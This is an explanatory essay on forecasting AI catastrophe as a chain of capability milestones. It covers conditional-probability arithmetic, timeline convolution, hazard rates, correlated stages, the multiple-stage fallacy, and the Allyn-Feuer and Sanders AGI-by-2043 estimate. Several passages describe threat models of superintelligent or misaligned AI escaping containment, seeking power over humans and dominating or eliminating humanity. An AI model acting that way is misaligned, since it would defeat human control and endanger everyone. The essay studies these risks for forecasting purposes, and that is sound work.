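# Forecasting AI Catastrophe as a Chain of Capability Milestones

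## How a milestone chain turns stage forecasts into a total risk

A milestone chain is a way of forecasting the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. The forecaster imagines AI passing through a series of capability levels. For example, AI might first become able to do all the programming at an AI company, then all the research there, and then become far better than any human at nearly every kind of intellectual work. For each level, the forecaster estimates whether and when AI will reach it, and how likely a catastrophe is before AI reaches the next one. The forecaster then combines these estimates into a single probability of catastrophe.

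"Catastrophe" in these forecasts usually means something permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which people might live through in material comfort. None of these has ever happened, so forecasters have no historical rate to use. They can get around this by breaking the question into stages. They have evidence about how fast AI is getting better at programming, and they can at least argue about what would follow if it became better than every programmer, but they have very little basis for guessing the chance of extinction directly.

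### What goes into a chain

A *milestone* is a level of AI capability defined precisely enough to date its arrival. A *stage* is the period between AI reaching one milestone and reaching the next, and its length is the *gap*.

To build a chain, the forecaster needs an *arrival distribution* for the first milestone, meaning a probability for each date on which it might arrive, and an estimate of the time between each milestone and the next. Each milestone also has a *reach probability*, the chance that AI ever reaches it, given that it reached the earlier ones and that no catastrophe has happened yet. This may be well below 100%, since progress could stall permanently or governments could forbid the next step. Each stage has a *stage risk*, the probability of a catastrophe during that stage, given that AI gets to it without one. Most of the problems with these forecasts come from ignoring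 the "given that" conditions.

*My AI Opinions*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, gives forecasts for a chain of this kind. Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median estimate is that ten years will pass between AGI and a "point of no return", after which humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not eliminate it, he gives a 30% chance that something else will permanently curtail human potential.

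### One product, or a risk at every stage

Two different calculations go by the name of a chain, and they behave quite differently.

A *conjunctive chain* is a list of things that must all happen for there to be a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum (2016) built an early formal version in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Their scenario has five steps: humans build a "seed" AI that can improve itself; it does so, producing successively more intelligent AIs; the process ends in superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects; the superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world; and it uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe. They then redrew the scenario as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how a nuclear plant might fail. An OR gate means that any one of several conditions is enough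 to cause the event above it, and an AND gate means that all of them must hold. For this catastrophe to happen, all six conditions at the top of the tree must hold: superintelligence must be possible by this route, someone must build the seed AI, containment must fail, human attempts to make the AI's goals safe must fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it.

Barrett and Baum left the numbers out, because they thought many of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. With numbers, the probability of a conjunctive chain of premises A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ is

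P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | all the earlier premises)

where the upright bar means "given". The product can never be larger than the probability of its least likely premise, and every further premise either lowers it or leaves it alone. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's six-condition argument about power-seeking AI as its example. It sets against this a *disjunctive* model by Nate Soares, in which any one of several conditions is enough for disaster, so that the total is at least as large as the largest single probability. It also notes that real disasters can mix the two.

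A milestone chain with a possible catastrophe at every stage is a mixture of this sort. Write r₁, r₂, r₃ for the reach probabilities of the milestones and s₁, s₂, s₃ for the risks of the stages they open. Then

total risk = r₁s₁ + r₁(1 − s₁)r₂s₂ + r₁(1 − s₁)r₂(1 − s₂)r₃s₃ + …

Each term is the probability that the catastrophe happens in one particular stage. This requires AI to reach every milestone up to that point, every earlier stage to pass safely, and this stage to go wrong. Each term is therefore a conjunctive chain, and adding the terms gives the probability that the catastrophe happens in one stage or another. The essay *AI doom is not only disjunctive* describes a similar pattern for AI projects, where disaster from any particular AGI project requires many things to go wrong and is relatively unlikely, but there will be many projects over time and one disaster is enough.

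If AI is certain to reach every milestone, all the r's equal one and the formula shrinks to

total risk = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…

which is one minus the chance of getting through every stage alive. This is again a product, though now a product of the things that must go right.

Suppose a forecaster gives three milestones reach probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the stages after them risks of 1%, 5% and 20%.

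| Stage | Chance that AI gets there with no earlier catastrophe | Stage risk | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 = 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.7 = 55.4% | 5% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 31.6% | 20% | 6.3% |
| Total | | | 9.9% |

Nearly two thirds of the total comes from the last stage, even though AI reaches it in less than a third of cases. Doubling the first stage's risk from 1% to 2% raises the total only to 10.6%, while doubling the last stage's risk raises it to 16.2%. The total also depends heavily on the probability of reaching each milestone, and therefore on whether the forecaster expects AI progress to continue. If the forecaster had treated all three milestones as certain, the same stage risks would have produced a total of 24.8%.

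The total also rises as AI advances, even if the forecaster never changes an opinion. When AI reaches the first milestone, r₁ becomes one and the remaining risk is 12.4%. It rises to 16.4% at the second milestone and 20% at the third. If a forecaster's published estimate doubles over ten years, the only reason may be that AI kept improving.

### Putting dates on the milestones

The total so far has no dates in it. Those come from the gaps: the second milestone arrives at the date of the first plus the gap between them, the third arrives one more gap later, and so on. Since both the date and the gap are uncertain, the forecaster has to add two probability distributions, an operation that mathematicians call convolution. For each year, one adds up all the ways of getting there:

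P(second milestone in year t) = the sum, over every possible gap g, of P(first milestone in year t − g) × P(gap of g years | first milestone in year t − g)

Suppose the first milestone arrives in 2028 with probability 0.3, in 2030 with probability 0.4 or in 2034 with probability 0.3, and that the gap before the second is one year (0.4), three years (0.3) or ten years (0.3), whatever the first date turns out to be. The earliest of the nine combinations, 2028 plus one year, puts the second milestone in 2029 with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. Adding up the combinations gives a 49% chance of the second milestone by 2033 and a 61% chance by 2035, so the median is 2035. Adding the median gap of three years to the median first date of 2030 gives only 2033, because medians do not add in general. Gap estimates tend to have a long tail on the slow side, which pulls the sum later.

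When there are many gaps, the sums become unwieldy, so forecasters use simulation instead. A computer draws a random date for the first milestone and a random length for each gap, adds them up, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which a milestone arrives before 2035 is the probability that it will. In the same run, the computer can also draw whether each stage brings a catastrophe or passes safely, which lets forecasters calculate the risk by a given year, such as 2040.

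Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used simulations to forecast the arrival of the *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods used a series of intermediate milestones, each strictly harder than the one before, so that AI would have to pass them in order and the time between them could not be negative. They modeled most of these gaps with lognormal distributions, which have the long tail just mentioned. Lifland's 80% interval for one gap runs from half a month to 18 months, which gives a median of three months but a mean of about eight.

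Lifland and Jurkovic also sampled their gaps with a positive correlation, reasoning that if one capability turns out harder than expected, the others probably will too. If the gap in the small example follows the first date as closely as the probabilities allow, with short gaps after early dates and long gaps after late ones, the chance of the second milestone coming in 2029 rises from 12% to 30%. The chance of it coming in 2044, the latest possible date, rises from 9% to 30%. The median goes back to 2033. Positive correlation between gaps therefore makes very early and very late dates more likely, and a forecaster who leaves it out will be too confident that the date falls near the middle of the range.

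Published dates may depend on assumptions that a risk forecast shouldn't make. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, for example, assumes no large-scale catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. These assumptions are sensible for forecasting technology, but anyone who uses the resulting dates in a chain has to account for the chance of a long pause, either by lowering the reach probabilities or by lengthening a gap.

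### Cutting a stage in two

Mathematically, it makes no difference how many stages a chain is divided into. If a stage with a 20% risk is split into two equally dangerous halves, the chance of surviving both must still be 80%. The chance of surviving each half is therefore the square root of 0.8, or about 89.4%, which makes the risk of each about 10.6%. This is slightly more than 10% because the second half only matters if the first goes well. The same stage could be split into twelve months with a risk of about 1.8% each, and the total would still be 20%.

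People don't take square roots when they make forecasts, though. A forecaster who considers each half separately may think 15% sounds about right for it, or even moderate, but two risks of 15% combine to 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. In a conjunctive chain, where every premise must hold, the same kind of mistake makes the estimate too low. A premise worth 50% is equivalent to two premises of about 71% each, and a forecaster who gives each of the two 60% ends up with 36%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, uses the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for making an event look improbable by listing many stages and giving each too low a conditional probability. Critics of chains of things that must go right say that those chains make catastrophe look too likely.

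The estimates of 20% for the whole stage and 15% for each half cannot both be right, but the arithmetic doesn't show which is wrong. Thinking about the halves may have brought to mind a danger the forecaster had overlooked, in which case 28% is the better estimate for the whole stage. To find out, the forecaster can estimate the stage both ways and, where the answers differ, look for the reason.

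Splitting a stage into shorter ones does not change the total risk if the risk is expressed as a *hazard rate*, the monthly probability of catastrophe for a world that has so far escaped one. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a hazard rate to model a single long stage, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Adding the monthly rates gives a total, H, for the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. Gan uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which going through the stage at full speed takes a year and a half and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. That corresponds to an H of 1.386. Dividing this H among two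 stages or eighteen leaves the total probability at 75%.

Hazards also show that the length of a gap can affect the risk as well as the date. Gan distinguishes *state hazard*, which builds up with every month that a model of a given capability exists, from *step hazard*, which comes with each gain in capability, regardless of how long the gain takes. If the whole 75% risk were state hazard, spread evenly over the 18 months, crossing the gap in nine months would carry a 50% risk. If it were all step hazard, the risk would still be 75%. A forecaster who lists gaps and stage risks in separate columns has made an assumption about how the two are related, perhaps without meaning to.

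### When the stages have a cause in common

Both chain formulas hold whether or not the stages are related, as long as each probability is conditional on everything before it. It is easy to make the mistake of estimating each stage on its own and then combining the estimates as if the stages were independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one would not change the probabilities of the others. Independence is seldom plausible in AI forecasts. For example, if giving an AI safe goals turns out to be very hard, that raises the risk at more than one stage.

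Multiplying the average probabilities of the premises in a conjunctive chain underestimates the total risk when the same conditions make every premise more likely. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two kinds of world. In the first, safety is hard and institutions cope badly, and each of six premises on the way to catastrophe is 90% likely. In the second, each is only 30% likely. The premises are independent within each world. Each premise averages 60%, so a forecaster who multiplies the six averages gets 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. But the premises are not 60% likely in either world. The probability of catastrophe is 0.9⁶, or about 53.1%, in the first world and 0.3⁶, or less than 0.1%, in the second. With even odds, the total probability is 26.6%, almost six times the forecaster's answer.

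The conditional probabilities show where the difference comes from. The first premise is 60% likely. If it is true, we are more likely to be in the bad world, so the second premise becomes 75% likely. The third is 84% likely given the first two, and the remaining three are about 88%, 89% and 90% likely, each given the premises before it. The product of all six is 26.6%. Conditional probabilities that rise to 90% are correct here, though they would look absurdly pessimistic to someone who had not considered the common cause.

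Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a starker version in terms of safety measures. Suppose ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of disaster is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that whatever defeats one defeats them all, the probability is 10% and the other nine safeguards add no protection. Reality will be somewhere in between. Dung and Mai examined seven AI safety techniques and seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related criticism of "linear" models that arrange the protections against AI in layers, and argues that the relationships between the layers make the probability of doom higher than it first appears.

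Ignoring dependence can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Suppose AI is certain to reach three stages, and there are again two equally likely kinds of world. Each stage carries a 30% risk in the dangerous world and none in the safe one. The average risk per stage is 15%, and treating the three risks as independent gives a total of 1 − 0.85³ = 38.6%. The true total is half of 1 − 0.7³, or 32.9%, so ignoring dependence overstates the risk by about a sixth.

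The risk at the first stage is 15%. Surviving that stage is some evidence that the world is safe, so the risk at the second falls to 12.4%, and surviving the second lowers the risk at the third to 9.9%. Dependence between stages concentrates the bad outcomes in the same worlds. This makes a catastrophe more likely if it requires six bad outcomes at once, but less likely if one is enough, because humanity goes extinct in a world with one fatal stage just as it does in a world with three.

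Reliability engineers have long known this. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) defined precisely what it means for quantities to move together. A set of random variables is *associated* if any two functions of them that never decrease as the variables rise have a covariance of zero or more. Roughly, this means that any two sensible summaries of how high the variables are tend to be high at the same time. Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, a lecture course at the University of Oslo, prove that wrongly assuming associated parts are independent leads to an underestimate of reliability for a machine that needs all its parts to work, and an overestimate for a machine that needs only one. The two examples above are the same cases, with "the premise holds" or "the stage ends in catastrophe" in place of "the part works".

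Most machines are neither purely one nor purely the other, and for those Huseby and Dahl conclude that there is no general rule for which way the error goes. The same is true of milestone chains when the reach probabilities are below one. In the example of three stages with risks of 30% or zero, AI might also advance more readily in the dangerous world, so that the second and third milestones each have a reach probability of 0.9 there and 0.1 in the safe world. Using the averages, 0.5 for reaching and 15% for risk, gives a total of 24.1%, but the true figure is 30.4%. The stage risks are the same as before, yet ignoring dependence now understates the total risk instead of overstating it. To tell which way the error goes, a forecaster therefore has to know what depends on what, not just that the chain leaves out dependence.

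### What counts as reaching a milestone

Two forecasters who agree about the future can still put different numbers in a chain if they define its terms, such as "catastrophe", differently. Gan counts an irreversible loss of human control over AI as a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, without committing to the view, that losing control is not itself a catastrophe and that the disaster depends on what the AI does afterwards. A future in which a benevolent superintelligence runs everything would therefore count as a catastrophe in Gan's model but as a safe outcome in Barrett and Baum's.

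The names of the milestones are a bigger problem, because much of the rest of a chain is defined relative to them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, about a dispute over whether AGI had already arrived. Dean Ball had claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra and others disagreed. If Ball was right, a chain that starts with AGI in OpenAI's sense has already passed its first milestone, so forecasters no longer need to estimate when that milestone will arrive.

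Later that year, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". Cotra's own milestone of full automation of AI research was an example. Research counts as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Cotra called the 25% pretty arbitrary and defined three levels that do not depend on such a number. At *adequacy*, AI could keep research going without any humans, however slowly. At *parity*, removing the AIs would slow research more than removing the humans. At *supremacy*, research would speed up if the humans left.

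Cotra expected AI to reach adequacy in AI research within roughly two years, parity within four and supremacy within five. Any of these could reasonably be what a forecaster means by "AI can do AI research", but switching from adequacy to supremacy multiplies the median wait by two and a half, even if the forecaster's beliefs about AI stay the same. The choice of milestone also changes the risk assigned to each stage. A stage that begins at adequacy includes about three years in which AI is taking over the research that produces its successors, so its risk includes whatever could go wrong in those years. If the stage begins at supremacy, those dangers belong to the previous stage, and a chain with no earlier stage omits them.

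## Two chains criticised as too long: Trump's nomination and AGI by 2043

The best-known criticism of multiplying stages concerns a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the news site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Donald Trump was leading the race for the Republican presidential nomination, but Silver thought he would lose it. Silver's article "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom" listed six stages Trump would have to survive: the free-for-all of the early campaign, a period of heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the party's convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 2%.

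Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes Silver's reasoning about the last stage. Silver wrote that even if Trump made it that far, the party would go to extraordinary lengths to avoid nominating him. Parties want a nominee who will carry out their agenda and can win in November, and Silver found it hard to think of a candidate who did worse on both counts.

By the second half of March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Two were left, so Silver's method implied a 25% chance. Prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied about 75%. Trump won the nomination.

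### Three ways to get a number that is too low

In a Facebook post that March, Yudkowsky used this forecast as his main example of the multiple-stage fallacy, which he had earlier called the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its own parts. Yudkowsky worried that people use the warning against this mistake to justify long lists of stages.

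Yudkowsky's main complaint was about conditioning. Silver's probability for the delegate stage should assume that Trump had already survived the scrutiny, done well in the early states and outlasted most of his rivals. If all that had happened, Trump would be a stronger candidate than he seemed in August 2015, and the party would be worse at stopping him. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to win delegates in the spring. He added that even people who know the rule may not manage to follow it, because imagining a long shot win four times changes people's minds much less than watching it happen.

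Forecasters are also reluctant to give high probabilities. Yudkowsky worked backward from the market price and got something like 90% for Trump accumulating enough delegates and 80% for him winning the convention after that. In August 2015 those numbers would have sounded absurdly overconfident, especially to readers who had learned that things people call 90% likely usually happen less often than that. But a forecaster who never goes above 80% for any of ten steps will never get a total above 11%, whatever the event is. A skeptic who wants a low number also has a reason to list more steps.

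Yudkowsky's remaining complaint was that people overlook other routes to an outcome and so treat avoidable stages as necessary. He didn't think this mistake had done much damage in Silver's case, though he said he had often seen it elsewhere. He advised giving up the whole style of reasoning, which he said he had never used himself.

### The defense of multiplying

Yudkowsky called his second example "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". The blogger Jeff Kaufman had tried to estimate the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a company would freeze him when he died and someone would later revive him. He listed about thirty things that could go wrong and gave each a probability.

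Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered the charges one at a time. His probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in the original post had explained. For example, the chance he gave of his cryonics company going out of business was the chance given that society had not collapsed. He had also tried to update on the success of earlier steps. He gave a low probability to simulating his brain being too expensive, because a civilization able to scan it would very likely have cheap and powerful computers. He left out alternative routes because he thought there was only one serious candidate. He gave reviving the frozen body itself, instead of scanning the brain, a chance of under 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the tissue from ice are so toxic. He had fixed a threshold before building the model and would have signed up if the result had come out above it, so he was not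 looking for a low answer.

Kaufman accepted some of the criticism. In his first version, the catch-all categories for "other" failures had added up to a 75% chance of failing for some unlisted reason, and he later reduced them. He also agreed that it is really hard to imagine a series of successes and fully take them in, which he called a reason to trust such predictions less.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post showed how hard it can be to condition each step on the earlier ones. Kaufman's estimates implied only about a 3% chance that a person gets frozen and stays frozen properly. If that happens, something has gone surprisingly well, and one likely explanation is that cryonics has become a large and successful industry. That would make almost every later step easier too, including developing the technology for revival. Kaufman would have had to revisit most of his thirty numbers with that explanation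 in mind, along with any others he could think of. He may have multiplied conditional probabilities, as he said, and still have made them too pessimistic.

Several people objected to the word "fallacy". The equation for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, and a commenter on the web forum LessWrong jokingly called disbelief in it the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". The commenter thought Yudkowsky had identified a real problem, but that it comes from treating optional stages as required or from failing to condition on the earlier ones. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post complained that the name blurs the difference between making these mistakes and simply using stages. The name lets people dismiss an estimate because it has many stages, without finding anything wrong in any of them.

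I think the defenders are right about the mathematics, but Yudkowsky's advice depends on whether people can produce good conditional probabilities, and neither side offered much evidence on that. Kaufman pointed to the "conversion funnels" that businesses use to predict how many people will become customers. They estimate the share of people who will get past each step and multiply, which he said works much better than guessing the final share directly. But a business can measure each step on its previous visitors, and nobody can do that for a party convention with Trump in the lead. A more relevant remark, quoted in the same discussion, came from someone who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament team. This person said that the top forecasters there used this approach all the time and had good records.

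### What a single nomination can show

An event with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty, so Trump's nomination doesn't prove that Silver's figure was wrong, but it is some evidence that it was. Suppose someone starts out 90% confident that the right figure was 2% and 10% confident that it was 12.5%. Trump's nomination should raise their confidence in the higher figure from 10% to about 41%. The increase should be smaller than this, because Yudkowsky picked the example after the forecast had started going wrong. A similar forecast about a candidate who dropped out at the second of six stages would not have become the subject of a famous post.

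Comparing Silver's 25% with the markets' 75% in March is more useful, because it bears directly on the conditional probabilities. It is still slightly unfair to Silver, because in August he had to average over all the ways Trump might get through four stages, including narrow escapes that would leave him weak, whereas traders in March knew how he had done it. If half of those ways led to a 75% chance of nomination and half to a 25% chance, the right conditional estimate in August would have been 50%, still twice what Silver's stages implied.

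Silver had moved away from the six coin flips well before March. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) reproduces his list of the odds he gave over the following months: 5% in September, 6% in November, around 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January. Nobody had voted by January, so at least four of the six stages were ahead. Four stages at 50% each would have given 6%, while a forecast of 12.5% implies about 59% for each.

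*We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver's post-mortem, in which he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. He would have reached about 12.5%, which is about right by his later standard, if he had listed three stages at 50% each instead of six, or kept the six and given each about 71%.

Silver didn't blame the stages, however. The biggest mistake he admitted to was making the early forecasts without a statistical model. Sam Wang, who ran a rival election-forecasting site at Princeton, agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016). He thought the data had pointed clearly toward Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond them, acting as a pundit. If that is the explanation, a forecaster could have made the same mistake with a single number for the whole race, and plenty of pundits did. The six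 stages may then have made Silver's opinion look more careful without causing it. One election can't show which explanation is right. That would take experiments, or a comparison of the records of many forecasts made with and without stages.

### Ten conditions for AGI

The most elaborate chain to face the same criticism is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). The paper was an entry in an essay contest on the future of AI set up by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking foundation. It follows the contest in defining *transformative AGI* as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less, and it sets that cost at $25 an hour. AI that was smarter than people but cost more would not count, nor would cheap AI that excelled at some jobs but couldn't do others.

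They named ten things that would all have to happen by 2043 and gave each a probability, conditional on the ones before it.

| What has to happen | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Someone invents a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% | 3.8% |
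| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
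| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

No single factor in the table is extreme. Their geometric mean is about 58%, so ten steps at 58% each would give the same total. The geometric mean would have to be about 79% for a total of 10%, and about 93% for even odds. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to put in their own numbers and predicted that they would find it hard to get above 10%. That prediction is correct, but Yudkowsky would have predicted the same for any list of ten steps.

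"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" acknowledges the fallacy and admits that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". It argues that it avoids both of the errors that make such products misleading. First, its steps are generic, so the chain doesn't assume a particular kind of algorithm or schedule, and the paper sees no parallel path that the chain leaves out. Second, its probabilities are conditional. The 46% for chips and power is for a world already well on its way to transformative AGI, and would have been much lower otherwise. The paper also assumes that such a world would have a higher risk of war, regulation and engineered pandemics than ours, and a lower risk of natural pandemics.

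When critics in the online discussion of the paper called the estimate overconfident, Sanders answered that the critics were too sure of themselves. He considered each of his factors quite uncertain, and said it was "precisely our uncertainty about the future which leads to a small product". One reader wanted to drop the factors for learning speed and chip production, and Sanders replied that dropping a factor means giving it a probability of 100%.

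This is correct as long as the events are well defined and all of them are necessary. Otherwise, uncertainty about each one doesn't justify a low overall probability. For example, a forecaster can be unsure whether AI will need better algorithms or more chips without being sure that it needs both.

### Are all ten necessary?

Much of the criticism was about this. One commenter could not work out what the 60% for algorithms referred to. A poor algorithm may reach human level if it runs on enough computing power, and a good one needs less, so "we have the algorithms" isn't a separate event from "we have enough chips". The commenter compared the method to saying that the sum of five random quantities has a one in 32 chance of being above average, because each of the five must be above average. The true chance is one in two, since a large value for one can make up for a small value for another.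 Sanders replied that the multiplied probabilities were conditional. The commenter pointed out that even perfect conditioning gives the probability that all five quantities are above average, when the question was about their sum.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for some of this trade-off in the third factor, as the commenter later acknowledged. They started from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ computer operations a second, and spread their forecast over a wide range of possible requirements for AGI. This estimate accounts for most of the factor's 16%. Sanders said that he could fairly easily be persuaded to lower it somewhat, and that cutting it by a factor of ten to a hundred would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the third factor. That would raise the total to between 0.65% and 0.9%.

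The commenter tested the brain estimate against self-driving cars. Driving uses much of what the brain does, including vision, prediction and control of movement. If driving takes even 1% of the brain, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate implies that a car should need at least 10¹⁸ operations a second, yet existing cars drove themselves with about 10¹⁴. Sanders called this an excellent argument and said that maybe they should change their view, though he found himself resistant. He answered that the cars still learned far more slowly than teenagers and coped badly with unfamiliar roads, and that a system able to handle any road might need far more computing power.

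A different objection is that the last five factors cover events that could derail progress, but the chain includes none that could speed it up. Another commenter proposed three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superhuman AI that supplies the missing scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for the field. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world on course for transformative AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise have missed that date, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance each, it is still about 3%. The commenter conceded that this may be too generous, because a world that is going to miss the deadline may miss it by decades, in which case a boom would not be enough. Sanders accepted that anyone who gives weight to these events will get a much higher number, and called doing so very reasonable.

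The same commenter found places where the estimates were not properly conditioned on earlier steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that war would derail AGI, mainly because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. But the factor for war comes after the one for chip production, and Taiwan may matter much less in a world that has massively expanded its chip industry. Sanders agreed that they might have stayed too close to today's distribution of factories. He also clarified that the last five factors were the chances of avoiding a derailment in a world that would otherwise reach transformative AGI in time. On that reading, it makes sense to count a pandemic that comes long before AGI.

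These repairs to the derailment factors could raise the total to only 1.1%, even if all five were certain to go well. Anyone who puts the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at 10% or 50% has to disagree with the first five factors, either with the numbers or with the idea that they are five separate hurdles.

Sanders and his most persistent critic agreed that the underlying disagreement was about how much AI would speed up its own development. If AI can do AI research, better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computing and better robots may all follow from the same cause, and the later conditional probabilities should be close to one. Sanders expected some acceleration, but not much before AI was close to transformative. He argued that even an AGI that matched a human researcher in ability and price would not change much at first. AI companies could already hire from millions of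 smart people and don't, he reasoned, so a lack of intelligence can't be what holds them back. Another reader answered that such an AGI would be worth far more than an extra employee, because it could work around the clock, copy itself and pass on what it had learned. The probabilities in the table mostly reflect Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's side of this dispute, so multiplying them can't show which side is right.

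### The factors in late 2026

The forecast can't be confirmed until 2043, and it would fail before then only if transformative AGI arrived. But some of the individual factors already look different.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that by 2043 there would be algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. That now looks low. By December 2026 the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These models don't do nearly all human work, so the event hasn't happened, but 2043 is still seventeen years away.

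Learning speed is harder to judge, because readers disagreed about what the factor meant. Critics said in 2023 that AI had already passed this test, because AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, had taught itself to play at a superhuman level in three days. Sanders was thinking of jobs that AI can't easily practice in simulation, such as teaching children to swim or running a company. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, since a computer can check many of the answers quickly, so progress in them is weak evidence about the jobs Sanders had in mind.

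Something similar is true of the $25-an-hour factor. Critics noted in 2023 that GPT-4 could already write text for much less than a person would charge. But that factor concerns the cost of an AI that can do almost any job, and jobs that no AI can yet do have no AI price to compare. The case for expecting such an AI to be very expensive has weakened, because today's models do expert work in mathematics and programming on chips that already exist.

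None of this settles the factor for robots. Sanders had a good argument for treating them as a separate obstacle. Plenty of intelligent people would be happy to control a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, but hardly any company hires them to do it, which suggests that the robot bodies aren't good enough. We also can't judge how much chip production has to grow until we know how much computing power AGI needs, and one of the critics thought that existing production would be enough.

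No derailment had stopped AI progress by late 2026, but this is weak evidence against the estimated risk. The five factors together imply a 62% chance of derailment. If that risk were spread evenly over twenty years, there would be about an 84% chance of getting through the first three and a half years without a derailment.

Someone who now gave 90% to each of the first three factors and left the other seven unchanged would get a total of 7.6%, nineteen times the original. But leaving the other seven unchanged is hard to justify, because a world with cheap AGI that learns faster than people would have a lot of help designing robots and building chip factories, so those probabilities should go up too.

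Sanders also named some nearer tests. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that in 2030 a tourist would still be better than a self-driving car at driving in an unfamiliar city. He said he would take AGI much more seriously if, by then, self-driving cars could quickly learn to drive in new places with new rules and were spreading across all countries. 2030 is more than three years away.

The 0.4% is a reach probability with a deadline, and none of the ten factors is a stage risk, the chance that AI will be dangerous once it arrives. The estimate puts a low ceiling on the risk from transformative AGI before 2043, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 41% chance that it would arrive by 2100. AI could also be dangerous well before it meets their definition. One reader pointed out that the contest's organizers had said their real interest was the threat to human existence, and that a superhuman AI could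 pose this threat while costing far more than $25 an hour and having no robots. Removing the cost and robot factors raises the total to 4%. If such an AI also didn't need massive growth in chips and power, the total would be 9%.

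## Carlsmith's six premises and the people who re-estimated them

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders only estimated whether AGI would arrive in time, while Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied probabilities to estimate the risk of catastrophe itself. Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, considered a scenario in which people build AI systems that make plans and pursue goals, the goals turn out to be wrong, and the systems try to gain power over humans because power helps with almost any goal. He chose 2070 as the deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live until then.

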